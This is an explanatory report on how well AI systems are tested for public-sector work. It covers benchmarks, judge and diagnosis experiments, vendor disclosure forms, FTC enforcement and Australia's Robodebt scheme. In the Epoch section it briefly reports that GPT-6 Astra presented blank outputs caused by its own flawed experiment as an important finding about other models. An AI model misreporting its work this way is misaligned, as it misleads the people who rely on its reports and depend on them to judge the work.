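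The choice of questions can mislead too. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's marks on it don't predict how the model will cope with larger numbers. Training materials for caseworkers could have the same defect if they illustrate each rule with tidy examples.

The scoring is also poorly suited to official work, because about 81% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matches with an answer key. Under this scoring, a model that refuses a benefit for an unlawful reason gets full marks if the answer in the key is "refuse", but a tribunal could overturn the decision because of that reason.

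Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, which matters when an agency chooses between products. One model might decide 82% of 200 test claims correctly and another 78% of a different 200. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in three.

The percentages in the review are approximate, because pairs of specialists who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024, and more recent benchmarks often use longer, more realistic tasks, though few of these tasks come from government.

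### The missing benchmarks for public administration

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked what a benchmark would need before an official could learn much from it about using agents. They drew their answer from seven theories of public administration, automation and the spread of innovations. The text announces six criteria, though the screening scored five:

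- The tasks form a process, so that a mistake in one step affects the next.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The work is specific to the public sector, or has to meet the same requirements.
- The results include what the system costs to run.
- The results include a measure of fairness, such as whether the system does equally well in different languages.

The first criterion matters because an agency's decision is usually one step in a longer process. Someone has to gather the documents, notice what is missing, write to the claimant and record the reasons. According to Rystrøm and colleagues, studies of past failures in automated government often find that agencies concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it.

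The search on language models, benchmarks and agents found 1,304 papers, or 1,312 by the count in the methods section. A language model read and labelled each one. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only 1.9% of the papers reported fairness and 20.7% reported cost, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks combined a realistic sequence of steps with public-sector work. They covered judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security, but not benefits, social care or immigration.

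The researchers used a model to label 1,304 papers. To find out how many it would get wrong, they labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people on each. They then revised the model's instructions until its labels came closer to theirs, though the remaining differences were uneven.

| Criterion | Share of papers the researchers said met it | Share the model said met it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 8.8% | 27.3% |
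| Realistic | 46.9% | 63.6% |
| Public sector | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| Cost | 8.1% | 6.1% |
| Fairness | 8.8% | 9.1% |

Rystrøm and colleagues argue that the errors don't threaten their conclusion, because the model generally accepted more benchmarks than they did. It did so for process and realism, but it accepted fewer for public-sector work. It may therefore have missed benchmarks that an official would want to know about, and the count of eight could be too low. The keyword search would also miss any test described without the word "agent", and any that a ministry ran but didn't publish.

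The finding that no benchmark met every criterion is more reliable than the count of eight, because such a benchmark would have to report both cost and fairness, and the model's labels for those two matched the researchers' labels well. But meeting every criterion is a high bar. An agency could learn a great deal about how well a model judges benefit claims from a test that doesn't report the model's running costs. The lack of a perfect benchmark is less worrying than the fact that none of the eight covers benefits, care or immigration.

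Commercial testers may not fill the gap in tests of official work. GDPx, a benchmark released in November 2026, has 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they left out government because they wanted to follow the fields where they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest effect.

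### Following the law in a simulated court

The most direct comparisons of language models with human officials have involved judges. The legal scholar Eric Posner and his co-author Shivam Saran used language models to repeat two experiments that other researchers had run on American federal judges.

The first was an appeal based on a real case from the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he directed his help specifically towards the crimes. Half of the participants received a precedent that favoured upholding his conviction, and the other half received one that favoured reversing it. The experimenters also varied the general's character. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal.

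In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of precedent and general's character. The model followed the precedent more than the 31 judges did, and the general's character had little effect on its decisions. When the precedent supported conviction and the general was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, compared with about 40% of the judges. The judges were more lenient toward the sympathetic general, though none of their written reasons mentioned sympathy. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved much more like the model.

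There are several reasons for caution about this result. The precedent was only persuasive, so a judge could lawfully decline to follow it. A general's remorse might also be evidence of his state of mind at the time, so sympathy was perhaps somewhat relevant. And the trial judgment, at about 164,000 words, was too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summary, while the judges could consult the original.

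The newer experiment concerned a more ordinary dispute. A woman is seriously injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she receives the full amount, and the friend has to pay roughly half of it himself. Kansas law caps the award at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies. Some participants sat as judges in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to mean the state where both people lived, which was never the state where the accident happened.

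Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on this case 200 times, and it reached the legally correct answer every time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the 61 federal judges reached the correct answer 52% of the time. Several older models did worse than GPT-5, and some, including GPT-4o, avoided the damages cap much as the judges did. GPT-5 is old by the standards of late 2026, so current models probably have little trouble applying a stated rule to a short file of settled facts.

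Whether GPT-5 was the better judge is a harder question. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, though the law called for it in 46%, which suggests that many of them thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. One can object that the Kansas legislature had settled that question. If judges avoid a cap they dislike, what the driver owes depends on which judge he gets, and he cannot plan for that or argue against it, because the judge will give other reasons in the opinion.

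Legal realists take the opposing view that judges depart from formal rules for moral and practical reasons, and that law improves and keeps public support partly because they do. Posner and Saran point out that fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps on damages of this kind. They add that the law students were also more faithful to precedent than the judges, and few people would conclude that students should take over the courts. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they argued that AI should support human judges, not try to replicate them.

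Separating the two states resolves part of the disagreement. South Dakota's standard leaves room for discretion, and Posner and Saran themselves doubt that it requires the answer in the experimenters' key. The experiment may therefore have counted a defensible decision as an error when a judge there chose the law of the state where the accident happened. Wyoming's rule leaves no such discretion, yet only a third of the judges in Wyoming applied the cap when the accident happened in Kansas and the injured woman was the sympathetic party. That fraction is imprecise, because each version of the case had only about eight judges, but it is hard to explain as lawful discretion.

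The argument for following the rules is stronger for a benefit agency than for a court, because a caseworker normally has no authority to develop the law. The argument is weaker when the rules tell the caseworker to consider what is "reasonable" or "exceptional". The experiment has no reliable answer key for those questions, so GPT-5's perfect score is little evidence of how well it would handle them.

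The 200 runs are also limited evidence, because they are repeated attempts at eight versions of one case. They show that GPT-5 answers that case consistently, but not how it would do on 200 different cases. If it misread some other rule, it might do so in the same way for every claimant, whereas 61 judges would at least make different mistakes.

In both experiments, too, someone else had already settled the facts. The war-crimes file came with a statement of agreed facts, and a previous judge had made findings about the car accident. Neither experiment tested whether models can decide what happened, which is much of official work. Officials may have to decide, for example, whether a man really lives apart from his wife or whether an asylum seeker is telling the truth.

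### Diagnosing simulated patients

In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI describes a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, gathering the facts themselves by asking questions and ordering tests before they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials.

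This is a much better test than an exam that supplies every relevant symptom in a paragraph, because it requires asking for information. It still favours the machine in some ways. Journals publish cases that are instructive, and few generalists will have seen many of the diseases involved. In practice, a generalist with such a patient would call a specialist. The 36% is therefore a poor estimate of how often hospitals get these cases wrong, and an agency that quoted it as the human error rate would be comparing the software with generalists working alone.

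The study's results on more typical emergency cases partly address the objection about rare cases. MAI-DxO scored 80% on these and the physicians 47%, a gap of 33 percentage points, which is down from 47 but still large.

The simulation has other limits. Simulated patients give answers written in advance, whereas real ones may be confused, frightened or unable to describe their pain. Every case also ends in a known diagnosis, but many people who come to an emergency department have nothing seriously wrong with them. A system that is excellent at identifying diseases could still send too many healthy people for scans. Nobody's treatment depended on the system's answers, so the study can't show whether patients would live longer.

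A medical claims office has to decide whether a treatment is necessary under the terms of a policy, which requires more than a correct diagnosis. The study supports trying MAI-DxO on real patients under supervision, but it provides very little evidence about how well the system would judge which claims to refuse.

### Level on an index, far apart at work

Much office work has no answer key like those used in the court experiments and the diagnosis study. There may be many acceptable ways to summarise a file or plan an inquiry, and someone has to read the result to know whether it is any good.

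Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested language models on its own work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used lists of requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

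Hong and colleagues count a mark of 65% as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work. The requirements also differ in importance, so a report can meet most of them and still be wrong about its main point. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those blanks as an important finding about the other models' abilities.

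The second round, in November, tested newer models. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Yet the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, so an official who used the index to choose between them would have seen little difference.

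An index can hide differences even between subjects that benchmarks cover well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the earlier GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in programming. The gap in Epoch's office tasks is more troubling for an agency, because official work resembles those tasks more than it resembles mathematics or programming.

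Hong describes some weaknesses in language models that would matter in a government office. The models tended to rely on their first attempt and had trouble picking out the key findings, which are most of what a caseworker needs from a summary. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an agency that asks a model to check its own summaries may get too favourable an assessment.

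Epoch's study is limited to a small number of tasks at one research organisation with demanding standards, and none of them involves deciding anyone's entitlement. The 17-point gap might shrink or reverse on benefit files. Results also go out of date quickly. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the first round because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time, and in the second round two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Epoch's method would be more useful to an agency than its scores, because the agency could grade a model's work on its own files as it would grade a new employee's.

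### Tests inside government

A child welfare agency in a large Canadian city has come close to doing this. It worried that caseworkers were staying involved with some families for too long, which burdens those families and leaves less time for others. Each family has a service plan with goals, such as a father learning to control his anger, and caseworkers record what happens in long notes. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with the agency to see whether software could use those notes to track a family's progress. They labelled a sample of notes by hand and compared their labels with a language model's.

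The tools could signal progress and flag departures from a case's plan, which might help a busy caseworker notice a neglected goal. They failed to detect cases whose course depended on judgement grounded in social work training, which are the cases where caseworkers would most want help, according to Moon and colleagues.

The model was Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024 and is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current one might do better. But the researchers chose software they could run locally because the notes were so sensitive. Other agencies will face the same constraint and may be unable to use the strongest commercial models, however well those models score. The study also tested only whether a model could follow a case, and did not measure whether families fared better when caseworkers had its help.

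The British Home Office has put a language model into everyday use to summarise asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that the tool saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case in the pilot. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot.

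Removing the faulty summaries makes the time saving look better than it might in ordinary use. A caseworker who receives a faulty summary either spends time finding the fault or relies on it, and an average of the good summaries includes neither case. If caseworkers read the whole transcript to check the summary, little of the 23 minutes may remain, and if they don't, they are relying on the tool to have kept whatever mattered.

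About 22% of the summaries failed in the later checks that Illingworth reported. If those summaries were a random sample, the failure rate across all summaries would probably be between 17% and 28%, well above the 9% in the pilot. The tool itself may not have got worse, since the Home Office may have marked more strictly the second time or the interviews may have got harder. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the failed summaries contained a mistake that could change a decision. A wrong date for a journey might be trivial in one claim but make a truthful woman appear to have contradicted herself in another.

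Neither percentage measures whether officials made the right decision. An accurate summary can leave out the threat that made someone flee, and a caseworker can reach the right result despite a bad summary because she remembers the interview. To measure the tool's effect on decisions, the Home Office would have to compare claims decided with it to similar claims decided without it, and have someone who didn't know which was which review the outcomes. Appeals could supply some of the evidence, but they would mostly reveal wrongful refusals, since a person granted asylum by mistake has no reason to appeal. A tribunal may also allow an appeal because of evidence the caseworker never had.

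## What evidence do agencies see before they adopt a system?

The Home Office piloted its asylum tool, so it had its own figure for the tool's error rate before general use. Many smaller public bodies have only what the vendor tells them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees involved in AI purchases in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024). All seven cities were already using AI from outside vendors, and five could not build their own.

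The employees stressed that AI goes through the same purchasing process as everything else a city buys. Under that process, staff can adopt a cheap or free tool without the checks that a large contract would trigger. But price is a poor guide to the harm a tool can do. Johnson and colleagues point out that government employees already use general tools such as ChatGPT in work as serious as child welfare cases. The sample leaned towards large cities, and smaller places probably have less expertise and bargaining power.

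### Where a buyer can ask for evidence

Suppose the benefit agency is considering the fraud software that its vendor calls "90% accurate". A public purchase often starts with a tender, in which the agency describes what it wants and invites bids. If the agency asks for "AI-powered fraud detection", any product with that label qualifies. The agency could instead ask each bidder how many guilty and innocent people its software flagged in a test on ordinary claimants, and reject bids that leave out the answer. The agency has the most bargaining power at this stage, because several vendors still want the contract. Some agencies also send bidders a disclosure form with questions about how the system works and how the vendor tested it.

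The agency may then run a pilot, a limited trial in its own offices. If it measures only staff satisfaction or time saved, it learns little about accuracy. To measure accuracy, it also has to check some unflagged files for fraud the software missed. A vendor may offer the pilot free, which can keep it below the price at which the usual checks begin, and after six months the staff may have arranged their work around the tool.

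The contract can make payment depend on an acceptance test, in which the buyer checks that the product meets the agreed specification. The buyer of a payroll system might rerun last month's payroll. The agency could test the fraud software on 2,000 randomly chosen files that investigators have fully checked, and refuse to pay if it flags more than 5% of the innocent claimants. But the agency can enforce only what the contract promises, and "90% accurate" is too vague to enforce. Payment terms can also create bad incentives, as in a Medicare programme that pays contractors a share of the money saved when they turn down claims.

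When the contract comes up for renewal, the agency should have better evidence about its own claimants than the vendor had, including how many flags investigators confirmed and how many people won appeals. It may need to repeat the acceptance test whenever the vendor changes the model, since the two versions of Epic's sepsis model performed very differently. Leaving the vendor is harder by renewal, though, because the agency would have to retrain staff and move data. Johnson and colleagues found that recent reforms had not solved the cities' lack of leverage over vendors or their uncertainty about who should look after a system once it is in use.

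### What vendors write on the form

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the AI FactSheet, a disclosure form for vendors to fill in. Its 23 open-ended questions cover a system's purpose, training data, performance and oversight. More than 300 public bodies use it, and the coalition keeps a searchable public collection of completed forms. The coalition mainly checks that a vendor has filled in the form, and leaves each government to judge the answers.

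For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored the forms separately, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and then settled their disagreements. The rubric gives one point for little or no useful information, two for partial information and three for specifics. To get three points on performance, a vendor had to give its test method and results, name who ran the test, and say when it would test again.

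Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting full marks. Twenty-two forms got the lowest mark on training data, and 22 got the lowest mark on testing, including 21 that reported no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance but gave no number. No form got three points for its performance figures, and no reported evaluation used publicly available data, so an agency could not rerun a vendor's test or use it to compare two products.

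A typical vendor answer was "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". An agency can't tell from this which questions the vendor asked, who judged the responses, or how bad the other 10% were. Another vendor reported that its office chatbot scored 79.5% for precision, against a target of 90%, and defined a precise answer as one that was correct and addressed the question. This was among the better answers and earned two points. Other vendors answered the question about performance with savings, such as a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A busy office would want to know that, but also whether the reports were accurate.

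The scores measure only what the vendors wrote, and some vendors may have had test results they did not disclose. The reviewers also had to decide which questions on the form matched each part of a rubric designed for other documents. But they were experts in evaluating AI, and an ordinary purchasing officer would probably learn less from the same answers. The vendors had also chosen to join a scheme meant to encourage disclosure, and those that did not join may well disclose less.

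### Why vendors hold back

Several vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors reading their disclosures. American public-records laws let outsiders request documents a company has sent to a government, and the coalition publishes many of the forms anyway. One vendor said it would not want to describe its methods because "that's our edge". Small companies without lawyers were especially cautious. Many vendors also build their products on another company's language model, so they can't describe training data they have never seen.

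These reasons explain the missing training data better than the missing test results. A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model doesn't know everything OpenAI trained the model on. But it can still test the finished chatbot on 500 residents' questions and count the wrong answers. Publishing that count would not reveal the company's prompts or code.

A simpler explanation lies in the incentives. Vendors often treated the form as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. A company that reports 79.5% accuracy looks worst if every other form promises "high accuracy", even if it is the only one that has tested its product. Buyers do not always press for more information. A city finance specialist told the researchers that her office didn't care about the programming, only whether the product solved the problem. That is a reasonable priority, but the office would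 need test results to know whether the product had solved it.

Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless argue that the forms are useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor writes that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", the agency can then ask, for example, who does the reviewing and how often they change a result. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect answers because it "felt safe in the relationship" and knew that nobody was trying to catch it out. The agency and the vendor could then work on the system together. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone, and suggest that agencies add independent audits, pilots or tests of their own.

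Conversations with vendors could plausibly give agencies better evidence, since a vendor may say in a meeting what it would never publish. But the support for this comes mostly from interviews with people already active in the coalition, and the researchers did not follow purchases to see whether the evidence improved. The agency also needs someone who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and both vendors and officials said that agencies may lack that expertise. If the vendor gives its most candid answers on a call, the agency needs to write them down, preferably in the contract, or an auditor or tribunal will have nothing to examine two years later.

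### Registers and inventories

An agency could also learn from others that already use a product, and public registers ought to help it find them. Canada's federal government published its first AI Register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries. Each entry has fields for details such as the system's purpose, users, developer, data sources and stage of development. None of the fields the paper lists is for test results. One is titled "results", but many departments use it to describe benefits they hope for, such as smaller backlogs. A department can therefore complete its entry without giving an error rate.

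The Canada Border Services Agency's register entry for SSAName3, software that flags high-risk travellers and goods, contains almost nothing about how officers check the matches. Yet the system draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other in the register. Other entries are more helpful to a prospective buyer. Some describe legal research tools as pilots and mention that staff are comparing the tools' output with ordinary work, so another department would at least know whom to contact.

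The register covers 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the Canadian government, though some of the others may have no AI to report. Das and colleagues could not find an entry for Chinook, a tool that immigration officials have used in processing visa and study-permit applications. They do not know whether the department left it out or listed it under another name. Canadian departments must also assess the impact of automated decision systems, but the researchers cite a count in which only 4% of 303 government tools had a published assessment. Because they studied only what the register contains, they can't show how much testing departments have done and not reported.

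Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard goes further by including a field for the model's performance, though the department chooses which measures to report. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025. Departments have published more since then. Without an independent list of the systems in use, outsiders can't tell what share the records cover.

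Sidhu and Merluzzi (2026), in *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, report that the American federal inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies in 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Better record-keeping may account for some of that growth. For uses the government classes as high-impact, agencies are asked whether they tested the system beforehand, and they can answer yes without publishing the results. The inventory leaves out much military and intelligence work. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found gaps or errors in the inventories of 15 of 20 agencies.

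Sidhu and Merluzzi would rather have governments measure waiting times and wrongful denials than count tools. Their example is Wisconsin, which used AI to speed up occupational licensing and issued 35% more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period. This figure is more informative than an entry in an inventory, but other changes may have contributed to the rise, and the figure doesn't show whether the right applicants got licences.

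### What advertising law requires of a seller

American advertising law requires sellers to have evidence for their claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, can act against a company for making a false claim about a product, or for making a claim without an adequate basis at the time. The FTC therefore doesn't have to prove that the software fails. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, as Wang and colleagues want for predictive tools.

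DoNotPay sold a subscription, at one time for $36 every two months, to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025) lists the company's promises, which included "ironclad" letters demanding payment and the power to sue anyone at the press of a button. The company's website displayed praise attributed to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site for young writers. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could give the chatbot only a short phrase describing what had happened. Any further question got an irrelevant reply about account settings, and the service then produced a half-page letter demanding money.

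The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. According to the FTC, the company's employees had not checked the quality of the documents and advice that most of the legal features produced, and the company had not hired a lawyer to do so. The FTC also alleged that no one had trained the software on a comprehensive, current body of American law. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court ruled on them.

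The FTC's final order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from claiming that its service performs like a lawyer or any other professional unless it has "competent and reliable evidence", which the FTC defined as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must conduct and evaluate them objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The order did not set an accuracy level, so DoNotPay could go on selling a poor product if it described the product honestly. The FTC also turned down a request to make the company add warnings about errors and explain how its AI works.

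The FTC has applied the same rule in later cases. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, according to the National Law Review. The FTC alleged that the detector's model could classify only academic writing effectively, because it had been trained only for that. The FTC finalised its order against Workado in August 2025. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI abilities. In August 2026 the FTC finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an AI marketing service (FTC, 2026).

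### Why this gives little help with a public decision

The rule protects business customers as well as consumers, as Fleischaker notes, and it can also protect public bodies. Evolv sold AI weapon scanners to school systems, promising that they would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. The settlement that the FTC proposed in November 2024 would let certain schools cancel their multi-year contracts. Commissioner Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but opposed the right to cancel.

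Under US law, a vendor that advertises 90% accuracy should already have evidence for the figure, so an agency can ask to see it before buying, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The agency could also copy the definition of evidence from the DoNotPay order into its tender.

The agency also depends on the FTC to choose its case from among many, usually after the agency has signed the contract. Holland & Knight (2026) report that the FTC has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do, though it still pursues false statements about them. A careful vendor can also avoid making claims that can be checked. If it promises only "high accuracy" on its form, an investigator has no figure to compare with test results.

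The law offers even less to a woman whose benefit stops after the software wrongly flags her. She bought nothing and probably never saw the vendor's advertising. The Federal Trade Commission Act gives individuals no right to sue, and the state consumer laws that allow individual suits mostly cover customers. If the FTC took up the case, it might make the vendor change its brochure and refund the agency, but her benefit would not resume until the agency or a tribunal reversed the decision.

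## How did benefit agencies come to automate wrong debts and fraud findings?

Australia's Robodebt scheme did not depend on a vendor's promises. Civil servants devised it themselves, and government lawyers warned before it began that its method might be unlawful. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used it to demand at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received benefits, according to the Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. About 381,000 of them paid, roughly $751 million in all. (Sums for Australia are in Australian dollars.)

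The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry in which the former judge Catherine Holmes heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents.

### A savings target and a legal problem

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and collected debts, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefit policy. For years, Human Services had compared the earnings people reported to it with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. Each year its officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for exact pay details. The department claimed a debt only after these checks.

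The government elected in 2013 had promised to control spending, and in January 2015 the new Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Officials at Human Services proposed to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, about fourteen times as many as officers would have reviewed over three years. The government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly from this plan.

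The department had respectable reasons to automate. Recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, which is easy to get wrong, so some really had been overpaid. Computers can also compare records far faster than officers can. But the Royal Commission pointed out a basic flaw in the forecast of savings. A discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already worked through the most promising files from those years, so their results were a poor guide to what the department would find in the remaining files.

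In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that the law tied benefits to what a person actually earned each fortnight, so the proposed calculation might not be lawful. A policy adviser added that the debts might be wrong. In February 2015 a memo to ministers, the Executive Minute, said that the plan would need a change in the law. Parliament would have had to change the rules for benefits people had received years earlier, and the Royal Commission thought this would certainly have met opposition.

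By 3 March the proposal for Cabinet said no legislation was needed. It left out the disputed calculation and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The Royal Commission found that Morrison, who had signed the earlier memo, should have asked why the legal advice appeared to have reversed. He has rejected the commission's findings against him.

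### What income averaging does

The disputed calculation was income averaging. The tax office's records often showed only a person's total pay for the year, so the software divided it evenly among the fortnights.

A hypothetical woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no earnings. She reports all this truthfully. In this example, which simplifies the real benefit rules, the first $150 of earnings in a fortnight has no effect, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

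| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit paid | $0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit paid | $425 |

Her employer reported $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software ignores $150 of that and takes half of the remaining $850, so it calculates that she received $425 too much in each fortnight on benefit. Over 13 fortnights the false debt is

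13 × 0.5 × ($26,000 ÷ 26 − $150) = $5,525.

She owes nothing. With the 10% penalty that the department could add, the demand would come to $6,077.50.

If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have spread the $26,000 over the fortnights she worked and found no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year. Averaging would also have done no harm if she had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, found that this was rare. ANU Reporter's *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports his findings that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income and that many people spent only part of the year on benefit. Whiteford adds in Austaxpolicy that the method suits students especially badly because the academic and tax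 years do not coincide.

A yearly income total doesn't show when someone worked, so better software could not have fixed Robodebt. It was what Raji and colleagues call an impossible task, in which the data cannot support the judgement. The same data had been adequate for choosing which files an officer should open.

### How recipients came to carry the burden of proof

Robodebt required recipients to disprove debts that the department would previously have had to establish. Recipients got a letter telling them to go online and explain the difference between two income figures. If they did not reply, or could not document their pay, the software averaged the employer's figure and produced a debt. The period could be five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business by then, and some people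 didn't want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits.

The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The designers therefore deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters, and managers told officers to send callers back to the website. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Replying could be as risky as not replying. The woman in the example might log on and confirm the $26,000 her employer had reported, because the figure was correct. She would have no warning that the software would then assign half of that money to months when she had no job.

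The department had good reason to expect this, because only about 40% of people had made contact in its 2015 pilots. It did not properly evaluate those pilots, and it put off testing the screens on users until 2017. In September 2016 it went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

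### Warnings that changed nothing

In December 2016 and January 2017, the media ran many stories about plainly wrong debts, including an account of a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, told the minister in a letter that averaging was producing inaccurate debts. Ministers replied that they were recovering taxpayers' money and that the system had not changed.

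The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who covers the federal government, opened an inquiry. Social Services gave him a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, which supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the concerns it raised. In April 2017 he reported that the system produced accurate debts based on the available information. The debts were accurate only in the sense that the arithmetic was right. The software divided $26,000 by 26 correctly, but the answer wasn't what anyone had earned. Ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

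Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Several of its members ruled that an average could not, by itself, prove what someone had earned. Under the two departments' own rules, Human Services should have referred these rulings to Social Services, which could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal and settled the question. Instead, Human Services recalculated the debt of the person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn about them.

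In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the averaging was not permissible. The department never asked for a final version. When Madeleine Masterton, a benefit recipient, took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, Human Services recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. Its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who advised in September 2019 that averaged pay could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone. It then settled a second case, *Amato*, accepting a court declaration to the same effect as the Solicitor-General's advice.

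### The repayments and the search for those responsible

In 2020 the government said it would refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the debts people had not yet paid. According to the Royal Commission, it returned $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

A class action settled for a further $112 million in 2021. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration", but he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that it was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) quotes him as saying that, given a choice between a conspiracy and a stuff-up, "one should usually choose a stuff-up". His court had not seen many of the documents that the Royal Commission later made public.

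Those documents allowed the claimants to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew, or did not care, that an act was unlawful and would probably hurt someone. The government agreed to a new settlement of up to $548.5 million instead of fighting the allegation at trial, and Beach approved it in June 2026. He thought the claim was strongest for the period from 2017 onwards, when the scheme's faults were apparent, but no court has ruled on the allegation.

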